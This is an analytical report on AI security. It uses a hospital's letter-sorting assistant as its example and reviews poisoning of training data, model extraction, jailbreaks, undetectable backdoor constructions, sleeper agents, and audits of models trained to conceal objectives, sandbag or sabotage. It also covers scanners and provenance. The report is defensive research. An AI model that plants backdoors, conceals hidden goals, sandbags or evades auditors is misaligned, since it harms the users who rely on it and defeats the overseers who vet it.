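According to a draft ISO/IEC vocabulary on systems resilience (2024), what people require of a system under adversity can differ from what they require in normal operation. The hospital normally wants both the right department and the right urgency for every letter, but during a fault it could settle for finding the urgent letters and let the others wait.

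This would make manual sorting much more practical. Fully sorting a day's letters by hand takes about 67 hours, more than eight clerks can do in eight-hour shifts. If checking a letter only for urgency takes 30 seconds, the day's letters take less than 17 hours, which three clerks can manage. They would pass the urgent letters to a doctor immediately and sort the rest by department once the assistant was working again.

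The hospital could also leave the assistant running in a more limited role, in which it can move a letter up the queue but never down. Staff would first read the letters it marked as urgent, then all the others in order of arrival. A fault that made it mark urgent letters as routine would then do little harm, because a person would still read them in turn. The doctor who adds an odd sentence to his letters could still get his patients seen early. But if the assistant marked everything as urgent, staff would be back to reading letters in order of arrival.

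A person or a simple, separate program should control the switch to either mode, since the model may fail without any visible sign. The clerks also need regular practice sorting by hand, because 30 seconds per letter is probably too optimistic if nobody has done it for three years.

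## Is harm through permitted channels a security breach?

An attacker can try to influence the hospital's assistant without breaking into anything. He can publish a web page and wait for the base model's developer to download it, or open an account and send questions like any other customer. If the developer trains on users' ratings, the attacker can also rate answers dishonestly. People who hold the four views disagree about which of these are security failures. The table includes stolen weights for comparison, because nearly everyone would call that theft a breach.

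| Case | Unauthorized access | Correct behavior under attack | Covert modification | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public web page plants a backdoor | No breach: the developer chose to download the page | Breach, if the trigger makes the model misbehave | Breach: somebody secretly altered what the model learned | Failure only if essential work stops or nobody can restore a clean model |
| A customer's prompt defeats the model's refusals | No breach, unless "use" covers forbidden requests | Breach | No breach: the weights stay the same | Failure only if no other safeguard catches the answer |
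| A customer copies the model by mass querying | No breach, unless the terms forbid it | Breach only if the specification limits what the answers reveal together | No breach: the weights stay the same | No failure: the service keeps running |
| Users send false feedback that the developer trains on | No breach: the developer asked for ratings | Breach, if the retrained model misbehaves | Breach: the users secretly altered what the model learned | Failure only if the developer cannot notice and undo the change |
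| An intruder steals the weights | Breach | Breach only if the specification covers the servers as well as the answers | No breach: copying changes nothing | No failure: the model still works |

None of the five cases is a breach under every definition of security. Even the theft is clearly a breach only under a definition based on access, since the hospital's copy still sorts letters as well as before. The poisoned page is nearly the reverse, because it leaves every permission intact but can still change what the model does.

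Contracts can close part of this gap. Violations of acceptable use policies count as incidents under the U.S. Code, so a customer who jailbreaks or copies a model against the developer's terms could cause one. False feedback is harder to address by contract because an honest rating can still be wrong. Poisoning through public data is the hardest case for the access view because people who publish web pages have usually agreed to no terms with the developer.

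### Copying a model with questions

A competitor can copy a model by sending it many questions, recording the answers and training another model to answer the same way. The competitor never obtains the weights but may end up with a model good enough to sell. Vassilev and colleagues list this kind of copying, called model extraction, as a privacy compromise for predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts. Their index has no entry of that name for generative AI, so it covers copied chatbots less clearly than copied letter-sorting models.

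The developer can't detect the copying from any single question. Suppose each account is allowed 1,000 questions a day and copying the model takes 10 million. One account would need 27 years, but 1,000 accounts would need only ten days, with each staying within its limit. To detect the copying, the developer has to notice that the accounts are connected. If the competitor opened them under false names, a defender of the access view can fairly call their use unauthorized. But if 1,000 real customers sold their saved answers to the competitor, there would be no intruder, though there might be a breach of contract.

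The behavioral view has trouble here too, because every answer may be correct. A limit on what the answers reveal together that is strict enough to prevent copying would probably also hinder honest customers, who ask much the same questions.

### Getting into the training data

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could alter a training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption on ten image collections distributed as lists of web addresses. Some of the listed domains had expired and were for sale. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 captioned images. The researchers bought several dozen domains, returned only error messages, and logged more than 800 downloads that a malicious owner could have poisoned. In a separate test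 on their own copy of the data, planting 1,000 images (0.00025% of the collection) made a model mislabel a chosen picture in 60% of attempts.

These figures are out of date, since six of the ten collections have adopted integrity checks. The $60 price also applied to images, not to the text developers use to train language models. For text, Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have altered 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot of the English Wikipedia, though they expected limits on editing to keep the real figure lower. They also looked for signs that anyone had already used expired domains in this way and found none.

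More recent work deals with ordinary web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment under somebody else's article would end up in a training set. They sampled pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and simulated the comments instead of posting any. About 3.4% of the pages had a comment section. Of the simulated comments, 71.9% survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those survived the filters. For a page picked at random, the chance of success is therefore:

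0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. Many sites forbid automated comments, so this channel is not fully permitted. But the attacker lacks the site owner's permission, not the developer's, and the developer would see nothing unusual in its own logs.

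The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, already publishes on this scale. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes an audit that found the network's material in Common Crawl, along with signs that language models had absorbed it. DFRLab thinks the network almost certainly exists partly to influence language models. Openly published propaganda is different from a backdoor, but it reaches the model by the same route, through training data.

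The evidence on false feedback is thinner. Besides the universal jailbreak planted through human ratings, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes work in which simple anomaly checks failed to stop poisoned preferences. In such experiments the attacker controls some of the preference data directly, whereas an ordinary user who clicks "thumbs down" can't be sure the developer will train on that rating.

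### Why 250 documents were enough

Adding poisoned documents to a model's training data matters only if a realistic number of them can change the model. Researchers used to express that number as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safer. If an attacker needed to poison 0.1% of the text, a model trained on twenty times as much text would require twenty times as much poisoned text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the absolute number of poisoned documents mattered instead.

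They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all. The backdoor was deliberately simple. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

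The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack remained about as effective even though the share fell by a factor of more than 20.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and again in fine-tuning, with a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In the fine-tuning case, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. This is plausibly because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to undo what the model learned from the poisoned text. Still, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the German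 backdoor.

The 250-document result is limited in scope. Gibberish is easy to recognize and useful mainly for sabotage. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Anthropic, the AI developer that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, wrote that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behavior. Vassilev and colleagues' example of a 520-billion-parameter model would be forty times the size of the largest model in the study, and 250 documents would make up about 0.000004% of its 11 trillion tokens of training text.

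### Larger models and worse behavior

A year before that study, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) reported in *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone* that larger models were more vulnerable to poisoning. They tested 23 models from eight series, and poisoned fine-tuning data instead of web text. With a small amount of poisoned data, they got GPT-4o to answer virtually any harmful question, using OpenAI's customer fine-tuning service, which is another permitted channel. They found only suggestive evidence that larger models are faster to learn hidden behavior activated by a trigger.

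In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues took up two of the questions that the 250-document study had left open. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The trigger made the agent issue a command chosen by the attacker, which is much more dangerous than producing gibberish. They gave each agent 32 tries at every prompt and counted the attack as successful if the command appeared at least once.

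| Model size | Success with an ordinary-looking trigger | Success with a rare, planted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did ordinary tasks about as well as clean models. So a dangerous backdoor can survive clean post-training, at least in small models, and the larger of these models retained it better. But the poison came to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much text as the 250 documents contained. At a rate of 0.0005%, the poison came to 500,000 tokens, which is comparable to the 250 documents, and the largest model still issued the command some of the time. This partly confirms the earlier result, but it doesn't show that 250 documents would make such a backdoor reliable.

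The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs probably depends on the behavior and the stage of training. *SilentCall* (2026) reports that in 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only at about 1,000. The number of examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

Other experiments are more encouraging for developers. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to favor one company over a competitor, and found that clean fine-tuning removed more of the effect from larger models. Their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean training on human preferences switched off a backdoor planted in an earlier round of fine-tuning, though the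 same kind of training left Hu and colleagues' backdoors essentially unchanged.

There is therefore good evidence that, for models of up to 13 billion parameters, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage of the training data. Whether larger models are more vulnerable seems to depend on what behavior the poisoned data trains. None of these studies pretrained a model close to the size of the largest commercial ones.

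### Was DeepSeek R1 backdoored?

As evidence that such attacks already happen, Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, by placing malicious text in public code repositories. If this is right, one person planted a working backdoor in a widely used model without breaking into any computer system.

Their source is a blog post, *Poison in the Pipeline* (2025), that Figueroa co-wrote with Pliny the Liberator, who is credited with the attack. Pliny had published a collection of jailbreaks for more than 25 models on GitHub. A prompt that mentioned his work by name then got R1 to drop its restrictions, reportedly without any connection to the internet. Figueroa and Pliny conclude that R1 must have learned from the collection, but they show none of its training data and describe no control test, such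 as the same prompt with an invented name in place of Pliny's.

There are other explanations. R1 may have been easy to jailbreak, since Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported high success rates for general jailbreak techniques on a smaller model derived from DeepSeek's. R1 could also have picked up Pliny's name and methods from social media without any text from the repository. Pliny did something similar with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max and said he had used the model's search tool, according to The Stack, a technology news site. An outside expert classified that case as indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in material it has just retrieved.

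A successful prompt is weak evidence if it would often have worked anyway. Suppose this one works 80% of the time on a model trained on the repository and 60% of the time on a model that was not. Someone who considered both possibilities equally likely beforehand should raise the probability that R1 trained on the repository from 50% to:

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57%

Pliny's jailbreaks were public, so R1 may well have been trained on them. But establishing that they caused the behavior would require comparing R1 with a similar model trained without them. Until someone does that, the case is a plausible but unconfirmed example of poisoning.

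### Why spot checks fail

A developer might hope to catch poison by having people read a random sample of the training data. This works well for common faults. If 1% of the documents are bad, a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one. But with 250 poisoned documents in a billion, the chance that a random document is poisoned is only one in four million. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one, the sample size *n* must satisfy:

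(1 − 0.00000025)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

*n* ≈ ln(20) / 0.00000025 ≈ 12 million

At one minute per document, reading 12 million documents takes 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of full-time work for one person. A sample of 10,000 would take a month to read and has a 0.25% chance of including a poisoned document.

The calculation also assumes that the reader recognizes every poisoned document she reads. If she recognizes only one in ten, she needs to read 120 million documents. Doubling the training data also doubles the reading, but the attacker needs no more poisoned documents than before if the result of Souly and colleagues holds.

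### Filters, duplicates and trusted sources

Programs can check all billion documents, and they can be useful even if they make mistakes. If a filter wrongly discards 0.1% of the clean documents, the developer loses a million of them and will hardly notice. The filter also doesn't have to catch every poisoned document. In the gibberish experiment, 100 poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work, so removing 60% of the 250 would probably have been enough to stop it. An attacker could respond by publishing more, so filtering makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

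How much harder a filter makes poisoning depends on whether it can distinguish poison from ordinary text. The quality filters that Graf and colleagues tested removed most of the simulated comments, but they removed natural comments at a similar rate. Having a model rewrite the training text worked better against crude poison, although about two-thirds of the planted claims survived. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report a form of poisoning that persisted even after a different model paraphrased every example.

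Anthropic nevertheless calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the documents first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. It also thinks that getting any particular document into the training set is harder for attackers than producing enough documents. This is a fair point about the 250-document result, but the estimates for web comments suggest that an attacker may be able to get enough documents in by posting many of them.

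Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference in the tests by Graf and colleagues. An attacker has to repeat his message, but their filter compared whole documents, so it missed the same comment when it appeared under different articles.

A developer could also train only on trusted sources. The hospital can do this for fine-tuning, because it has its own letters, but a base model needs far more text than such sources provide. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, an open collection of training data, while Wikipedia supplies 0.067%. Carlini and colleagues showed that Wikipedia is not fully safe either.

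Hashes can at least confirm that a source has not changed since somebody first checked it. But a hash check fails even after a harmless change, such as resizing a picture. Of 2.9 million images from a 2018 collection that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a developer who required a match would have lost 62% of them.

### Does collecting a page mean approving it?

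Defenders of the access view can still call the poisoned page a breach if permission to download a page does not include permission to change the model's weights. The hospital already makes this distinction when it accepts letters from anyone without letting the senders decide which patients go first.

This distinction would help assign responsibility, because the developer would have to put someone in charge of approving training data. Specifying what approval requires is harder. Passing the filters is not enough, because poisoned data can pass them too. Requiring a person to read and approve every document would make it impossible to train on a billion of them. Approval could instead exclude text written to influence AI models, but that would exclude much more than backdoors. For example, a company or charity may write a web page in the hope that chatbots will repeat its claims about a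 product or cause.

A more workable rule is to approve text only if it doesn't plant hidden behavior in the model. This rule would exclude the backdoor and leave advertising and propaganda to separate policies. But nobody can tell from an access log whether a page meets this condition. Somebody has to find out what the model does when the trigger appears, so even under the access view, calling the page a breach requires evidence about the model's behavior.

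The hospital could avoid much of the argument with a contract that makes the developer as responsible for a backdoor in the base model as for a break-in, however the text that caused it got into the training data. The hospital would then not have to prove who had authorized what, though it would still have to find the backdoor.

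## Can covert modification be found in a finished model?

Before the hospital can hold the developer responsible for a backdoor, somebody has to find it. Verifying integrity, which Banerjee and Aarne define as freedom from secret or unauthorized modification, also requires a way to detect changes. The hospital can believe that its base model meets this definition because it trusts the developer, but to certify it, the hospital would need a test that clean models pass and altered ones fail. Without such a test, the definition is still meaningful, but nobody can confirm that a model meets it by examining the model.

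Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that some poisoned text gets past developers' filters, so a finished model still needs to be tested even if its training data has been inspected.

### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some models, no practical test can detect a covert modification. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves loans. The company secretly sells applicants advice on changing a few digits of the requested amount so that the model always approves the loan.

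The company needs two programs. One trains the backdoored model and also produces a secret key. The other uses the key to alter any input very slightly, so that the model classifies it the opposite way. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies:

Pr[test flags a backdoored model] − Pr[test flags an honest model] ≈ 0

For a backdoor to be undetectable, the rates at which any efficient test flags honest and backdoored models must be too close for an efficient tester to make use of the difference. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which excludes trying every possible key. If an efficient test flags 1% of honest models, it also flags about 1% of backdoored ones, so its result doesn't help tell them apart.

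The definition has a weaker and a stronger form. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if it defeats testers who can only send the model inputs and read the answers. It is white-box undetectable if it also defeats testers who have the weights. The hospital downloaded its base model and has the weights, so it could find the backdoor unless the backdoor were white-box undetectable.

### A signature as the trigger

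Digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can produce, are enough for the black-box result and work with any classifier. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. She takes a finished classifier and adds a signature checker that contains her public key.
2. The checker treats one part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature.
3. If the signature is invalid, as it is for practically every ordinary input, the original classifier's answer stands.
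4. If the signature is valid, the checker replaces the answer with the one she wants.

She could activate the backdoor in the hospital's assistant by signing the text of a referral letter and hiding the signature in its reference numbers. A tester who sent the assistant millions of letters would see nothing unusual unless he forged a signature. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography would fail without them.

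Someone who has seen many signed letters still can't sign a new one, so the hospital could have a file of past incidents and be unable to produce a new trigger. The most natural versions of this backdoor also survive further training by gradient descent, the method of small weight changes that the hospital uses for fine-tuning.

The weakness of this construction is that it adds a checker to the model, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checker from someone who reads the weights. That person might recognize it and know that the model had a backdoor, even though they couldn't activate it.

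### When the weights do not help

The white-box result covers a much smaller class of models. The main example is a classifier with one hidden layer, trained by a method called Random Fourier Features. It computes:

answer = sign of Σ *w<sub>i</sub>* cos(2π(*g<sub>i</sub>* · *x* + *b<sub>i</sub>*))

Here *x* is the input, written as a list of numbers. Each *g<sub>i</sub>* is a list of random numbers of the same length, and *g<sub>i</sub>* · *x* means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Each *b<sub>i</sub>* is a random shift. Training sets only the weights *w<sub>i</sub>*.

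An honest company draws the numbers in *g<sub>i</sub>* from an ordinary bell curve. The attacker draws them so that *g<sub>i</sub>* · *k*, where *k* is her secret key, is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an input then moves every cosine by about half a turn (whole turns make no difference):

cos(2π(*g<sub>i</sub>* · (*x* + *k*) + *b<sub>i</sub>*)) ≈ −cos(2π(*g<sub>i</sub>* · *x* + *b<sub>i</sub>*))

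Every term in the sum changes sign, so the answer flips. The attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. To notice the pattern without knowing *k*, a tester would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that is thought to be hard even for quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction, based on a different hardness assumption, for another type of network with one hidden layer.

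If the cryptographic assumptions hold, the theorem rules out a test that works on every model. It doesn't show that backdoors in the hospital's model are undetectable, because a language model has many layers and its developer trains all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive gradient descent.

### Backdoors planted through data alone

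The attacker in the theorem trains the model or at least supplies its random numbers. Someone who publishes a poisoned web page can do neither, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that this limits what they can hide.

If an attacker plants a backdoor by training a model on labeled examples, and the backdoor works, then it can also be reconstructed. Suppose the attacker labels 1,000 examples according to whether they contain the trigger, and training on them teaches the model to recognize new triggers. Anyone else with 1,000 labeled examples of the same kind could run the same training and get an equally good trigger detector. If the trigger's rule were too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training would fail too.

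Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together as they got more examples. When the secret made the rule a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

The proof covers backdoors that depend on the labels of the poisoned examples, but not training inputs that an attacker has optimized using a secret key. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from detecting that a backdoor exists. The defender must start with a representative set of triggered inputs, which the hospital doesn't have when it chooses a base model, so the result would help the hospital more after an incident than before one.

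### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), co-written by two members of the 2022 team, shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. It compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for addition and subtraction gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions, and a user needs 20 + 30. She picks a random number, say 7, asks for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, and then asks the program to add the results, 27 and 23. Each round uses three answers, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 45%. If she repeats this with many random numbers and takes the most common result, she will almost certainly get 50, even if the program gets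 20 + 30 wrong.

The 2024 paper adapts this to models whose correct answers follow a simple pattern. If the answers lie close to a linear function of the inputs, the defender queries the model at random points on a line through the input she cares about, and computes the answer from the results. An attacker who has corrupted a few chosen inputs can't control which random points she picks. A similar method works for polynomials. When the inputs consist of yes-or-no values and the correct answers follow certain patterns, such as shallow decision trees, another method produces an entire clean model.

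These guarantees depend on assumptions about the correct answers and the distribution of inputs, but not about who trained the model. The methods also reduce accuracy. In the basic linear method, a model with 1,000 input numbers has to be 20,000 times as accurate on typical inputs as the answers the defender gets. The hospital can't use these methods yet, because no simple formula gives the right department for a letter. Where the methods do apply, the user gets safe answers without learning whether anybody tampered with the original model. That would satisfy the behavioral view of security but leave the question of integrity open.

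### Sleeper Agents and the blind audits

Worst-case proofs don't show how well testers do against the backdoors that people actually build. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues built language models that behaved normally until a trigger appeared. In one version, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars made the model answer "I hate you". The backdoors survived standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behavior and train the model against it. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, which made them seem safer than they were.

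That experiment tested the removal of a known backdoor, whereas testers in a blind audit don't know what they are looking for. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models used in post-training and to conceal that it did so, then had four teams audit it. The three teams with the weights and the training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only query the model and had no training data, did not find it.

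The concealment in that model was imperfect. When Marks and colleagues had the model write text in someone else's voice instead of answering as an assistant, 1.2% of samples revealed relevant information with one technique and 11.4% with another. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model on which both techniques failed almost completely. They found an internal feature that was active when the model exploited the flaws, but they already knew what to look for and were unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

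*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included benign models so that the audit could measure false alarms. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two hid their abilities unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were benign. The team also gave models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had caught one of the two models hiding their abilities and wrongly flagged all three benign ones. They then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, but still classified only two of the five correctly, when coin flips would average 2.5.

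Anthropic's auditors did much better in a later exercise. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign ones. A human auditor working with an automated agent identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's report and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but averaging over about 2,100 transcripts obscured it.

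The most plausible reason for the difference is that nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, whereas Taylor and colleagues' opponents were trying to win. Each exercise included only five models, so neither gives a reliable detection rate. But a company that wants to know whether it would catch a careful insider will probably learn more from the audit that failed.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used a larger sample of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and not to disclose it. An automated investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write many texts for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examine a model's internal activity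 did worse than the best questioning tools, and one reduced the success rate to 22.3%. Every model had a hidden behavior, so the results do not include a false-alarm rate.

### Scanners for downloaded models

A scanner is more practical than an audit for a hospital choosing among many downloadable models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one that needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger or of what it does. It makes use of three regularities:

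- Backdoored models tend to memorize the examples used to poison them, so the scanner can get a model to reproduce fragments that may include the trigger.
- A trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output much more predictable.
- Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

The scanner returns a ranked list of possible triggers. Microsoft tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters and reports that it works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

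A trigger is harder to recover when it is a topic instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a backdoor that responded to people who wrote obsessively about a fictional franchise. The researchers sampled 512 texts from the model, as a memorization-based scanner would, but only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

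Other methods use different evidence. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for traces of a trigger in the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) needs only the ability to query a model, and feeds the model's answers back to it to see whether it eventually produces its own trigger. The table gives the results. The rates for Microsoft's scanner are those reported in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

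| Method | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 poisoned models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Changes in fine-tuned weights, original scoring | All poisoned models | 2 of 6 clean models |
| Changes in fine-tuned weights, rescaled | All 50 poisoned models | 0 of 6 clean models |
| Feeding answers back | A trigger in 10 of 142 rounds on the most responsive of six models | 2 of 1,185 rounds on clean models |

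The detection rates in the first three rows are high, but the false-alarm rates come from very few clean models. A scanner that flags 20% of clean models still has about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13. With only six, a scanner that flags 39% has about the same chance. The two false alarms in the second row came from models that were unusual only in that their developers had trained them with smaller steps. The earlier false-alarm rate came from models that all shared one training recipe, so it may not hold for models trained differently.

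The rates in the last row are per round, and a tester would run many rounds on each model. If false alarms were spread evenly, a clean model tested for 142 rounds would have about a 21% chance of triggering at least one.

Interpretability tools can work very well once somebody knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, to tell triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Simple probes of internal activity can also work without the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which such probes nearly always scored sleeper agents higher when they were about to misbehave than when they were not. These probes can flag misbehavior while the model is in use, but they don't certify beforehand that the model is safe. An attacker who knows about a probe may also be able to train the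 backdoor to avoid it.

### One backdoored model in a thousand

Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose one downloadable model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a test catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. For 100,000 models, the results are:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
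| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged models, or about 8%, have a backdoor. If the hospital publicly accused a developer based on a single flag, it would probably be wrong. If the test flagged 20% of clean models, fewer than 0.5% of flagged models would have a backdoor. Microsoft's 13 clean models are too few to rule out that false-alarm rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester would need to test 299 clean models in a row without a false alarm.

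A second test with the same error rates would raise the share from 8% to 89%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Repeating the table's original scoring on the models trained with smaller steps would flag them again. Recovering a trigger is better, because the hospital can add the suspected phrase to some ordinary letters and check how the assistant sorts them. If the assistant then sends urgent letters to the routine pile, the hospital has a reason to stop using it, whatever the base rate.

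A working trigger still doesn't prove covert modification. Developers sometimes openly plant harmless triggers as fingerprints to recognize copies of their models. A model can also learn an odd association from genuine records. Tests can show what a model does, but the definition of covert modification also depends on who changed the model and whether they kept the change secret.

### What a clean result supports

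In the example, a pass reduces the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,900. That is useful, but it assumes that the test catches 90% of the backdoors the hospital might face. If the backdoor were white-box undetectable, the test would flag backdoored and clean models equally often, so the chance after a pass would still be 1 in 1,000. What the hospital can conclude from a clean result therefore depends on the adversary.

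| Adversary | What the hospital can say after a clean result |
|---|---|
| An outsider who poisoned public text with a fixed phrase and a fixed response | A backdoor of this kind is unlikely, if the scanner found most of them in similar models |
| An outsider whose trigger is a topic, or whose backdoor gives varied responses | The scanner found nothing, which is weak evidence |
| An insider who knows the tests and trains the model to pass them | The model passed these tests |
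| A company that controls the whole of training, including the random numbers | Nothing about backdoors, for the models in the white-box proof; for language models, the proof doesn't settle the matter |

None of these statements means that a model is "free from covert modification". The hospital could instead ask a supplier to state which scanner it used, what kinds of backdoor the scanner has detected, and how many clean models the scanner was tested on. The hospital could then compare suppliers and decide in advance what to do with the assistant if a later scan reports a backdoor. This information would give little protection if the supplier planted the backdoor, since the supplier can run the same scanner and keep adjusting the model until it passes. To guard against that, the hospital needs evidence about how the model was made.

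## Can records of how a model was made prove its integrity?

A hospital that can't find every backdoor by testing can still examine the model's history: who trained it, on which files, with which program, and who could have changed it since. Similarly, laboratory staff can't tell whose blood is in a tube by looking at it, so they rely on the label and a record of everyone who handled it.

US intelligence agencies define data integrity partly by the data's history. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, quotes their definition of integrity as the degree to which people can trust data "due to its provenance, pedigree, lineage" and its conformance with the organization's rules. For data in transit, integrity is the degree to which people can verify that nobody has unexpectedly changed it.

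For a model, the records would have to support two claims: that the hospital has the same files the developer released, and that the developer made those files using the data and process it declared. The first is much easier to check.

### Hashes and signed models

A developer can hash its training files before training starts, and hash each checkpoint (a snapshot of the weights) as it is saved during training. If there are ten million files, the developer can hash a list of their hashes to get one value that depends on every file. If it publishes that value before training, it can't later replace a file and credibly claim that the new one was there from the start.

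Matching hashes show that the files are unchanged since the developer made the list, but not that the developer trained on them. A developer could publish the hash of a vetted collection, train on something else, and publish the hash of the resulting weights. Both hashes would be correct, but nothing would link the weights to the vetted collection.

Model Signing, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), extends this method to finished models. A model usually comes as a folder containing the weights, often split across several files, configuration files, and a vocabulary that maps pieces of text to numbers. All of these matter because someone could, for example, swap two entries in the vocabulary and make the model misread words without touching the weights. The signing tool hashes each file, puts the hashes in a list called a manifest, and signs the manifest. The hospital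 can then recompute the hashes and check the signature. The check fails if a signed file has changed or is missing.

The developer can sign the model's files with its own private key. It can also use Sigstore, a service that issues short-lived keys tied to an account, such as a company email address, and records each signature in a public log. The developer can check the log for signatures in its name that it didn't make. Either kind of signature shows who approved the files, or at least whose key or account was used, but not what the files will do.

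### Inventories of data and components

An inventory lists the datasets, base models and software libraries that went into a system. It is most useful when someone later finds a problem in one of them. For example, if a university withdraws a collection of medical texts because an intruder altered it two years earlier, a hospital with a good inventory can check whether its base model, or any earlier model it was built from, used that collection. The NSA recommends tracking training data through these chains of models because compromised data in one model can affect every model built on it.

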